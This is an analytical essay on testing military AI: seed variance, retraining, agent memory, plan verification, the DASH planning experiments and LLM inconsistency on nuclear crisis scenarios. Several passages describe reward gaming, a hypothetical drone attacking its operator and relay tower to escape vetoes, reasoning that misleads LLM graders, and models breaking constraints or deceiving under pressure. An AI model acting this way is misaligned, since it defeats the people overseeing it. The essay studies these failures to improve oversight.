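Freezing a classifier ensures that every copy keeps giving the same label to the same picture. This is not a complete solution, because testers can infer less about the classifier from a good test score than they might think.

A model starts training with random numbers and sees its examples in a random order, both fixed by a setting called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same photographs by the same method, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9 percent correct with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the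 scores follow the usual bell curve, 95 percent of such models would score between about 15 and 24 percent. One model could therefore recognise one and a half times as many pixelated objects as another that had scored just as well on ordinary photographs.

A tester who tried pixelated pictures would notice the low average whichever copy he had. The spread is a harder problem, because the ordinary test could not show which models were better. D'Amour and colleagues call a training method underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. One model might recognise a truck by its outline and another by the road underneath it. Both rules work as long as every truck in the data is on a road, and which one a model learns may depend on chance.

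Later researchers have found the same effect, but its size varies widely. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes models that learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. The training runs started from identical values and differed only in the order of the examples. In each of the two set-ups that coped best with unfamiliar pictures, most of the five runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023), the spread between runs on unfamiliar pictures was 1.32 points for ResNet-50 and only 0.15 for ConvNeXt-small, a newer model. Three runs of each are too few to measure the spread well, but the difference suggests that a better starting model can remove much of the problem.

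Language models' scores also vary with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives results for five seeds on a range of language tasks, and the standard deviation works out at about 0.3 points on the steadiest task and 4.3 on the least steady. Pecher and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, report that some researchers blame small datasets or breakdowns in the training process, while others dispute this and point to underspecification, especially where the data are unfamiliar. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, shows that claiming one model beats another takes more evidence once the statistics allow for the seed. If a military buyer prefers one supplier's classifier because it scores half a point higher, that lead may be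 due to the seed.

None of these experiments involved a weapon, but they suggest that a test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. A supplier who repeats the same training for the next batch delivers a different model to test. In its manual for operational testers, the Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) tells them to allow for the same training data producing different models on different runs. They must also consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to fit another computer, which can change a model that everybody assumes is fixed.

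### Retrained and reissued

When engineers change a product, they run regression tests, repeating earlier tests to check that what worked before still works. They rarely repeat all of them. If a supplier changes a missile's battery, an engineer can trace what the battery affects, such as voltage, weight and heat, and test those. The results for the radar seeker still hold if it gets the same power as before.

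A learned model has no separate parts of this kind. Suppose a very simple classifier looks for tracks and a gun barrel, and gives each a value from 0 to 1 according to how clearly it detects them. It then calculates

score = 0.6 × tracks + 0.6 × barrel

and labels the vehicle a tank if the score is above 1. The enemy starts to drape nets over gun barrels, which halves the barrel value, and the classifier misses the tanks. Developers retrain it on pictures of netted tanks, and the training raises the weight on tracks from 0.6 to 0.8.

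| Vehicle | Tracks | Barrel | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the open | 1 | 1 | 1.20 (tank) | 1.40 (tank) |
| Tank under a net | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 (missed) | 1.10 (tank) |
| Excavator with its arm raised | 1 | 0.4 | 0.84 (not a tank) | 1.04 (tank) |

The update fixed the problem but also made the system label excavators as targets, although the new data contained no excavators. An engineer can spot this error on paper when the model has two weights, but ResNet-50 has about 25 million, and most of them contribute to many labels at once. A regression test would catch the error only if someone had thought to include an excavator with its arm up.

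An unchanged overall score gives little reassurance either. When D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of their 50 models, the two gave different labels to 16 percent of ordinary photographs and 51 percent of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects at odd angles and in odd places. Since all the models were about equally accurate, a developer who retrained one on the same data could issue a new version that had about the same overall score but did worse than the old version on some ordinary photographs, mislabelling up to 8 percent of the full set that the old version had labelled correctly.

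DoD requires test plans to state which regression tests follow each round of training, and it wants testers to automate these tests as far as they can. This is easy for an image classifier, because a computer can run thousands of stored pictures through each new version overnight. But testers can't put the new version through last year's live exercise, so they have to decide how far its results still apply.

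### What the old trials are worth

Suppose a system passes 299 live trials without a failure. By the success-testing rule, this supports a claim of 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. Developers then retrain the system. Most of its behaviour has probably survived, so the testers judge each old trial to be worth a fifth of a trial of the new version. That leaves 299 × 0.2, or about 60 trials, which support a claim of only 95 percent reliability at the same confidence.

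In general, if n old trials each have weight w, the reliability R that they support is given by

R = 0.05^(1/(wn))

| Weight of each old trial | Equivalent new trials | Reliability they support | New successes needed to claim 99% again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 99% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 98% | 149 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 95% | 239 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 90% | 269 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 299 |

The loss compounds if updates are frequent. If earlier trials keep one fifth of their weight after each update, a second update would reduce the original 299 trials to the equivalent of 12, which support a claim of 78 percent. To keep claiming 99 percent, the testers would need 239 new trials without a failure after every update, only a fifth fewer than if they started over.

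The result depends on the weight, which testers must choose by judgement. Two careful testers might choose 0.5 and 0.1 for the same update, and so claim 98 and 90 percent from the same trials. The 95 percent confidence now holds only if they chose the right weight.

Giving all the old trials the same reduced weight can also be the wrong correction, because an update may leave most behaviour untouched and ruin one part of it. If the retrained system always fails on a type of scene that makes up 3 percent of its missions, it can't be more than 97 percent reliable, but 60 new trials would have a 16 percent chance of including no such scene. Testers could give less weight only to old trials that resemble whatever the developers changed, but that wouldn't have helped with the excavator, which nobody had meant to change.

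Testers could better judge how much weight to give the old test record by looking at earlier updates of the same system. If the old record predicted the new version's performance well after each of the last twenty updates, giving it a high weight after the next one is reasonable. The weight is still a guess if the update is unusually large or responds to a new enemy tactic.

### The same software with a different memory

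When a model is retrained, somebody at least knows that a new version exists, but an agent's memory can change without anyone knowing. In the naval example from Richard and colleagues, an agent carries a picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It also gives the relieving officer its own inferences from earlier observations, mixed in with the observations and not marked as inferences.

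Suppose that at two in the morning the agent detects a slow vessel with no identification signal near a known fishing ground. It infers that the vessel is a fishing boat and stores this. The officer who takes over at four sees a fishing boat on the display and cannot tell that nobody has looked at the vessel. At five a second vessel with no signal appears nearby, and the agent infers that it is a fishing boat too, partly because it has already recorded one there. If each inference is right nine times in ten and depends on the one before, a chain of five has only a 59 percent chance of being right throughout.

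This kind of learning doesn't trigger a retest because, as Richard and colleagues point out, regression tests follow declared software releases. The records still list the system as certified and in its certified configuration. Nothing prompts the officer to be careful, so he is worse off than with a retrained classifier.

Testers can at least measure how much an agent's memory affects its behaviour by holding the software and the task constant and varying what the agent remembers. Richard and colleagues cite researchers who compared agents with and without a memory and traced differences in behaviour to what the agents had accumulated. Testers must first know how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs when its memory is the same. If it recommends a particular course of action in 80 percent of runs with an empty memory and 70 percent with a full one, they would need about 290 runs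 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is feasible in a simulator but not in live exercises.

In service, the agent could tag every stored item with its source and time, and mark it as seen or inferred. The relieving officer could then hide the inferences and check the rest. These tags have to be recorded when the agent stores the item, but Richard and colleagues report that developers seldom do this. Deleting a false item is not enough, because the agent may already have drawn conclusions from it and shared them with other agents. A correction has to reach all of those conclusions, including the shared ones, and in a fast operation it may arrive after somebody has acted on the mistake.

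### Freeze or adapt

The simplest remedy is to freeze everything, including the memory, and accept a new version only after a full set of tests. This keeps the fielded system identical to the tested one. But the enemy can still change, and a classifier that was not trained on netted tanks will keep missing them. May Casterline, who co-chaired the National Academies committee on AI testing, told Federal News Network that retraining should keep pace with conditions in the field.

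Invented figures can illustrate the choice between freezing a system and updating it. Suppose a frozen system starts at 95 percent success and loses two points a month as the enemy adapts. An updated system recovers those two points each month, but every update has a one in twenty chance of a fault that halves its success rate until the next month. These faults lower its average by 2.4 points. After one month the two policies are about equal, with the frozen system at 93 percent and the updated one averaging 92.6. After six months the frozen system is down to 83 percent, while the updated one still averages 92.6. If the enemy adapts more slowly, or a bad update is more likely, freezing stays ahead for longer. The averages also don't show that commanders can see a slow decline coming and plan around it, but may discover a bad update only when the system strikes an excavator by mistake.

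Captain Jason Nunes, a US Army signal officer, argues that the US military should let systems learn without retesting them after every change. His article *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning* appeared in Signal, the magazine of AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. He writes that machine learning is valuable because it improves software through many slight modifications, faster than programmers can. Directive 3000.09 requires tests after every modification, which he thinks cancels this advantage. He says that removing the requirement would also free programmers for other work and help the United States stay ahead of China. He replies to those who fear unexpected behaviour that a human must still order any use of force, and that machine learning is a narrow technique that will not make weapons hard to control.

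Nunes is right about the cost if every update needs a full set of live trials. At 299 trials per update, the 412th Test Wing's 1,900 missions a year would cover six updates of one system, with no room for other testing. Such a rule would in practice prevent weapons from learning in service. But the directive requires testers to check only that a change has not degraded critical safety features, and they can automate much of that work.

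Nunes's other premises are weaker. As the excavator shows, a slight change to the weights can have a large effect on how the system treats one kind of target. A human order doesn't make up for the missing test either, because the person who activates a weapon that chooses its own targets can't know that last night's update changed what it identifies as a tank. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on how far people can trust its performance. They find that the 2012 version of the directive, which used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", focused on the weapon's design and relied on rigorous verification, validation and testing. On that reading, the tests are part of how people control the weapon, so Nunes would be giving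 up indirect control and relying on direct control to be enough.

One compromise between freezing a system and letting it learn untested is to freeze the parts that act and let the rest adapt. Richard and colleagues describe a version for agents that separates memory and access to tools from the layers that take action. This leaves testers less to re-examine, but a frozen decision rule still makes different decisions when the information it works from has changed. Developers can also plan to return to an earlier version. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarises a paper agreed by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, recommends testing such rollback modes, especially in high-risk lethal autonomous weapons. A rollback makes the earlier test results applicable again, but it also brings back the earlier version's weaknesses,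 which the enemy may know about.

### Letting evidence expire

If nobody can say exactly when a test result stops being valid, officials can set an expiry date in advance. Suppose they decide that evidence about an agent loses half its weight every three months. The 299 trials support a claim of 99 percent at first, 98 percent after three months, 96 after six and 92 after nine. If the force requires at least 95 percent, its approval runs out after about seven months unless testers add new trials. The half-life is as much a judgement as the weight of a trial after an update. The advantage is that officials have to choose it before a unit in the middle of an operation has a strong interest in extending the deadline.

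The time since a test is a crude guide to whether its result still holds, because an agent may change more in one busy week than in three quiet months. Richard and colleagues therefore discuss approvals that lapse when behaviour changes by a certain amount, modelled on practice in aviation and nuclear power. To measure the change, they describe keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system exactly as certified, and periodically feeding it a sample of the inputs the fielded system has received. If the two give different outputs for 30 of 200 inputs, staff can examine those 30 to decide whether the fielded system has learned something useful or gone wrong.

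The twin detects that the system has changed, but not whether it has improved. It also works less well for an agent than for a classifier, because an agent's twin may request a drone picture that nobody took, and the comparison can't continue without it.

Another approach, borrowed from medical device regulation, is to approve a limited range of changes in advance. A developer might be allowed to retrain a classifier on new camouflage, but not to add a type of target. This suits updates that developers declare, but does little about a memory that changes by itself.

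### Predicting improvement

Engineers who develop conventional weapons have long used a method called reliability growth, in which they plot how the failure rate falls as they remove faults. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) deals with its use in defence programmes. In a common model, the expected total number of failures after T trials is

N(T) = λTᵝ

where λ sets the scale and β shows whether the weapon is improving. If β is 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate, and if it is below 1 they become rarer. Suppose a weapon fails 10 times in its first 100 flights and 20 times in its first 400. Four times as many flights produced twice as many failures, so β is 0.5. The average failure rate over the 400 flights is 5 percent, but the current rate, which is β times the average, is only 2.5 percent. The model gives engineers credit for their repairs without making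 them discard the early flights.

A similar curve for learning would replace the arbitrary weight with a measured trend, but only if learning behaved like repair. Strengthening a bent pin seldom damages the guidance software, whereas retraining can create a new fault while removing an old one. The trend also assumes that the tests stay equally hard, and an enemy who studies the weapon will make them harder. Butler and Finelli found that such extrapolation could not show that even ordinary programs met the very low failure rates required of flight software.

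A learning curve may still be worth trying for moderate claims, with a separate curve for each condition, because an average across conditions could improve while performance at night got worse. Testers should trust a curve only if it accurately forecasts the next version's failure rate, which they would check by counting that version's failures.

### Testing without a stop

If a system never stops changing, testing could continue for as long as it is in use. Engineers in the Pentagon's research and engineering office write that systems designed to keep evolving make fixed test configurations "a thing of the past", and that assessment must continue after fielding. The experts in the CNAS summary agree that testing should be continual, and want test plans to explain how to check that a fielded system still meets its goals.

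People who run tests have been less confident. In his slides *Test Design Policies and Practices*, Beyrodt (2023), a test design director, states that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". He would test the version that the developers deliver and include regression tests of the AI in follow-on tests. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Defense Department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating.

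Much of this disagreement arises because people mean different tests. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing for developmental work, where a computer can check each new version against stored data and simulations. An operational test needs crews, aircraft and a range, so nobody can run one every night. A sensible programme would run the automated tests on every version and hold live trials occasionally. Testers would then know a good deal about whether the model had changed, but much less about whether crews could still use it well.

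Continuous testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A test at 95 percent confidence gives a bad version at most a one in twenty chance of passing. If developers submit twenty bad versions in turn, and each independently has that maximum chance, the probability that at least one passes is 64 percent. DoD allows developers to repeat training until a model reaches the required score, which makes a lucky pass more likely. The department's safeguard is the testers' hidden data set, which is meant to grow over time. This works as long as testers don't report so much about each failure that developers can gradually work out what the set contains.

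### The evidence that is missing

Only a record of real updates could show how well old results predict new behaviour. Testers would keep every version of a system and, before testing each new one, write down the reliability they expected from the old trials and how much weight they had given those trials. They would then run fresh trials, including many in conditions the update was not supposed to affect. If the predictions held for 59 updates in a row, the testers could claim with 95 percent confidence that their method works at least 95 percent of the time for updates of that kind. With weekly updates, this would take about 14 months.

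Checking a 99 percent prediction takes 299 trials, so checking one for each of 59 updates would take 17,641, or more than nine years of the 412th Test Wing's missions. Most of the trials would have to use recorded data or simulation, with enough live trials to show whether those results could be trusted. DoD already requires testers to track versions of models and data and to relate changes in performance to earlier tests, so programmes that follow the manual should be collecting some of the information needed.

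Testing the effect of an agent's memory requires a different experiment. Testers would run four copies of one software version through the same missions many times, one with an empty memory and the others with memories from a day, a week and a month of service. If the four behaved alike within the agent's normal variation, the force could still safely rely on old test results after a month of use. If they diverged after a week, the force would have experimental evidence for no longer relying on those results after that point, at least for missions like those in the experiment.

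## Can tests cover the plans a system may form?

A planning system can respond to a new situation with a plan nobody has seen, even if its software is frozen and its memory is wiped after each mission. Those measures would keep the system identical to the version testers examined, but testers can try only a few of the plans it might form. They therefore need some reason to think those few represent the rest.

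Testers of conventional weapons group conditions that should produce the same behaviour, so that a few tests can represent each group. For a missile meant to hit ships between 2 and 40 kilometres away, ranges fall into three classes: too near, within reach and too far. Testers fire a few shots in each class, then add some just inside and just outside both limits, because programmers often make mistakes at the edges.

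Testing edge cases works only if somebody can identify them. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications failed at the same time. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, explains that part of the software apparently could not handle the time change at the international date line. Engineers soon fixed the fault, and the date line is an obvious case to test once somebody has thought of it.

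Plans are much harder to sort. In an example from Richard and colleagues, sorting them by type of action would put the harmless transfer of a maintenance unit in the same class as an order that leaves the main attack without its screening unit. They point out that testers may have complete lists of the units and data feeds, but nobody has a list of the reassignments an agent could build from them.

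The testers would catch this case if they used finer classes that also sorted reassignments by the unit's role and the time left before an attack. But the next dangerous plan might depend on something else, such as whether the unit carries the only radio relay in the valley. The features that matter in a missile shot, such as range, speed and weather, are much the same for every shot, while the features that matter in a plan depend on the rest of the plan and on the battle.

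### How many plans there are

An agent that has ten options at each of twelve steps can form 10¹², or a trillion, different plans. Testers who simulate a million missions will see at most one in a million of those plans. At a thousand simulated missions a second, trying every plan would take about 32 years, and a thirteenth step would raise that to 317 years.

These numbers are a smaller problem for testing than they seem. Testers don't need more trials merely because there are more possible plans, just as a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a larger country. A million simulated missions without a failure support the same claim about the failure rate whether the agent could have formed a thousand plans or a trillion. The agent also doesn't choose plans at random, and might use the same few hundred for most of its missions.

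But a poll is accurate only if the pollster samples the people who will actually vote, and testers would likewise have to sample missions in the proportions in which they will occur in war. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, doubt that testers will know those proportions, "even in the absence of an adversary". Suppose a planner fails in half the missions with a civilian convoy nearby and in no others. If convoys appear in 1 percent of simulated missions but 20 percent of real ones, the planner will fail in 0.5 percent of all simulated missions and 10 percent of all real ones.

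Sparrow and colleagues do not think this applies to every machine that makes decisions. Anti-lock brakes decide by comparing a simple sensor reading with a threshold, and ordinary tests cover them well. For systems that build a picture of the world and make their own plans, they think searching for trouble spots is more promising than sampling, but warn that it may not be enough.

### Errors along a chain

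Testers might hope to avoid the problem by testing the steps of a plan separately. If a plan has 50 steps, each step is 99 percent reliable, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 go right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60 percent. For the whole plan to succeed nine times in ten, each step would have to be about 99.8 percent reliable, and supporting that claim takes almost 1,500 successes in a row for each kind of step.

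Errors in a plan are seldom independent, because each step starts from the results of earlier ones. If an agent wrongly records at step 4 that a bridge is standing, it may send a convoy over the bridge at step 5, schedule the convoy's arrival at step 6 and count on its ammunition at step 7. The true success rate can therefore be higher or lower than 60 percent, depending on how the errors are related and what the testers measured.

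| What happens along a chain of 50 steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent | about 60% |
| The average step is 99% reliable, but errors come in runs of five | 90% |
| The agent notices and repairs half of its errors in time | 78% |
| Reliability falls steadily from 99% at the first step to 96.5% at the last | 32% |

In the second row, the errors are concentrated in fewer plans, so more plans contain none. The last row is the most worrying for testers because they usually test a step with correct and familiar inputs. The longer an agent works, the further it may get from any situation they tried.

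Testers therefore can't calculate the reliability of a plan from the reliability of its steps. They have to run each whole plan several times. Richard and colleagues describe a planning agent that gives two staffs different options for the same problem and inputs, although neither staff has made a mistake. They also cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the variation between runs, so their developers can't be sure the designs achieved anything.

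### Judging a plan

A complete test run is useful only if someone can judge whether the plan was good. Missile testers can look at the target, but nobody has a set of correct answers to check a campaign plan against. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any standard that separates right results from wrong ones.

A surprising plan may be brilliant or wrong. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program developed by Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. The program had estimated the chance of a human expert playing that move at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. In the fourth game, Lee made an unexpected move, and AlphaGo replied with several odd-looking moves that were in fact mistakes and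 lost the game.

Experts asked to grade AlphaGo's move 37 when it was played might well have rejected it. In Go this doesn't matter much, because a game has a clear winner within hours and developers can check a program's judgement over millions of games. An army carries out a campaign plan at most once, and the result may not show whether the plan was good, since a poor plan can succeed because the enemy blundered and the best plan available can still fail.

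Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers cannot tell from results alone whether a machine decides well. They divide a decision into perceiving the situation, reasoning about it and selecting an action. When the result is bad, testers need to know which part went wrong. Twice in early 2018, a Tesla in its semi-autonomous mode ran into a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour. Testers could not tell from the crashes alone whether the hardware had failed, the software had a defect, or the designers had knowingly accepted the risk. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers must have instruments that record what the system perceived and how it reasoned. They thought this possible in principle, but in 2018 nobody had such instruments, or a good description of the internal steps of sound machine reasoning.

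An agent built on a language model can write its reasoning in plain English, and developers can use another language model to grade it. Richard and colleagues report that rewording the grading instructions can change the grades even when the meaning stays the same. They also describe an experiment in which researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions alone, and the graders' false approvals rose by up to 90 percent. An army that relied on these graders might end up choosing the agent that explains its plans best. Richard and colleagues would use the graders to decide which runs a person should look at, but not to certify a system.

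### Goals satisfied in the wrong way

Since experts can't grade millions of plans, developers usually train and test a planner using a score that a computer can calculate. A system can raise that score without doing what its developers wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, yet on average it outscored human players by about 20 percent.

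The best-known military example is fictional. On 1 June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that earned points for destroying enemy air defences. It attacked its operator because the operator could veto strikes, and when it was no longer allowed to do that, it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. As Wood recounts, no such simulation took place. The Air Force denied it, and Hamilton said he had been describing a thought experiment and that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story illustrates how a badly chosen score could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

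Wood argues that even a real simulation of this kind would have been good news, because testers run trials to find such behaviour before a weapon enters service. He is right about failures as obvious as an attack on the operator. But a drone might also earn its points by destroying many unimportant radars and leaving the important one intact, and testers who looked only at the score would count that as a success.

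A commander's intent is even harder to turn into a score. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that coordinates several levels of command and changes their priorities during a campaign. It may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted, and its output would look the same either way. In a simulator, unlike in a real campaign, testers can tell the two apart by repeating the mission without the new intelligence. If the agent still changes the priorities, the intelligence was not the reason.

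There is some evidence that pressure makes this worse. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which many leading models broke their constraints or took a series of deceptive steps when pressed to achieve an outcome. Newer models did not reliably behave better than older ones.

### The Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared machine plans with human ones in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and an Air Force team build planning tools in about two weeks, and battle managers work on simulated problems. According to the Air Force, the tools in the first experiment, in mid-2025, sped up planning sevenfold without making more mistakes than people did.

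In the second experiment, human staff and AI tools chose weapons and aircraft for a set of targets. The staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) attributes these figures to Major General Robert Claude, who also warned that some of the machine plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a human checker needs more expertise to catch a subtle error than an absurd one. Henley's account for the Air Force, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", which is consistent with Claude's warning if the human plans also contained errors.

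Speed also makes the plans harder for people to check. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley mentions one case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to find them all. At 90 percent, 600 would still be invalid, and finding them all would also take 100 hours.

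In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports on a third experiment, conducted in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had an hour, about 20 pages of new documents, and unclassified data instead of the networks they knew. The company behind the 97 percent tool had cleaned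 up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The simulation also did not fully include the weather, which had caused errors in the second experiment. People added its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed.

Neither account gives the number of plans behind the 97 percent. If it came from 29 good plans out of 30, the tool's true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to nearly 100 percent. The 97 percent is also the best score among several tools, so luck may have raised it. If seven tools each produced 30 plans and had a true rate of 90 percent, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one scored 97 percent or better.

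More importantly, a "viable" plan can still be a bad one. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* defines a viable plan as essentially one that could work, given constraints such as fuel and the forces available. Computers are good at keeping plans within such limits, which people under pressure forget. But a plan that moved the screening unit away from the main attack might also have enough fuel and the right forces. One officer who used the tools in the third experiment described some of their output as "about 80% solutions", which she found a useful place to start.

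Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force's framework lists for turning a problem into an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. If each step were 97 percent reliable and errors were independent, 67 percent of plans would have no errors.

In May 2026 the Air Force began to link the steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes an experiment in which one company's tool identified possible targets, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's generated courses of action. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund reported faster decisions but gave no figure for the share of plans that were usable, because the analysis was still under way. In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization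 in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on workload and cooperation between the services but also gave no figure for the quality of the plans. The public record therefore shows that the tools are fast, but not yet how errors build up when one tool's output becomes the next one's input.

### The same question five times

The DASH accounts also don't show whether a tool gives the same plan when given the same problem again. The best evidence on this comes from tests using nuclear crisis scenarios. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 151 scenarios written by experts and asked each to recommend a course of action. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences about the danger. They put every prompt to every model five times and collected about 380,000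 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. A model's five answers to a prompt all matched on only 43 percent of these prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11 percent its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. The answers matched more often on other subjects, on about 65 percent of prompts about arms control and 99 percent of those about whether a state should build nuclear weapons. The models almost always rejected building them.

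A tester who asks each question once can easily miss such behaviour. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, a single run has an 80 percent chance of not showing it. The tester needs 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

However, consistency doesn't show that a model is safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Much of DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear answers was due to its inconsistency, since 78 percent of them came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

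The experiment is a limited guide to military planning. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before every run, so the five prompts were not quite identical, and they used a setting that leaves some of each answer to chance. A developer could change that setting to reduce the variation, but this would not improve the model's judgment. Choosing among five options is also much simpler than forming a plan. When the researchers offered "none of the above" in a sample, the models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. No human experts answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether 43 percent is worse than people would do. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested.

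An earlier study, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), let five models answer in their own words. All five gave inconsistent answers, and the differences went far beyond wording. The models were more consistent when the researchers asked for a response to one specific incident rather than to the crisis in general. The researchers suspect that a narrower question leaves fewer reasonable answers. If so, that would favour giving planning agents small, well-defined tasks.

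Small changes in a scenario can matter even more than chance. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers against one another in 21 simulated crises. Against other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. Payne ran few games and did not repeat them under identical conditions, so chance may explain part of these differences. But a tester who had used only scenarios without a deadline would have called GPT-5.2 passive and badly misjudged how it behaves when time is running out.

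*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), however, reports on four models that played repeated games about war and peace. The models differed greatly in how readily they went to war, but changes to the rules affected them in similar ways, and leaving out any one model did not alter the main results. Testers may therefore be able to predict how a change in conditions will shift a model's behaviour on average, even if they can't predict its next answer. Knowing the average helps an army choose between models, but it is less useful to a commander who will get only one plan.

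### Checking for forbidden outcomes

Testers who believe in extending existing methods can reply that they don't need to see every plan if they can define the actions no plan may include. A program can check each proposed plan against a list of rules, however many other plans the agent could have formed. Engineers can then concentrate their tests on the checker, as with run-time assurance in aircraft.

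Armed forces already accept some weapons on this basis. Sparrow and colleagues note that the Pentagon fields weapons containing explosives after analysts have shown that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in ten million. No test programme could demonstrate a chance that low. Analysts can do so because everybody agrees that the outcome to prevent is an accidental explosion, and because physicists understand what causes one.

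Suppose the rule is that the main attack must always have a unit screening it. A checker that enforced this rule would stop the dangerous reassignment, and any other plan that ordered the unit away, even if no tester had imagined it. It might miss a plan that sent the unit's fuel elsewhere, so that the unit halted six hours later. To catch that, the checker would have to predict fuel consumption and movement, and its prediction could be wrong. Rules about outcomes therefore leave fewer gaps than rules about actions, but they are harder to check because they need a model of the battle.

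Rules can also cover the order of events, for example that reconnaissance must come before a strike. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks the recorded sequence of an agent's steps against such rules, even when the agent words its plan differently each time. Some of the researchers they cite would accept a rule that an agent obeys with a stated probability. Ordinary success testing can support a claim that the agent obeys a rule 99 percent of the time. That rate might be good enough for a rule about keeping fuel in reserve, but not for a rule against striking hospitals, which a checker would have to enforce every time.

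The method misses bad plans that break no rule. Committing the reserves a day too early can lose a battle, but no army would forbid the move in advance, because on another day it would be right. Richard and colleagues think formal checks work better for outer limits than for mission goals, since nobody can prove that a plan satisfies an order as loose as "delay the enemy's advance".

### Human staffs also differ

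Another reply is that human staffs also produce different plans from the same orders, and armies have never tested every plan a staff might write. They train officers, let experienced commanders judge the plans, and regard variety as useful. Ohlund makes the same point about variety in plans made by machines. A bomber may be able to approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling or jamming, and a commander who sees many options can keep some open.

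This reply works when the agent only offers options and a competent officer has time to compare them. Variation between runs may even help, because a second run may produce a better idea. The reply works less well when the officer sees only one plan, which may be the one in five that recommends a nuclear threat, or receives 300 at once.

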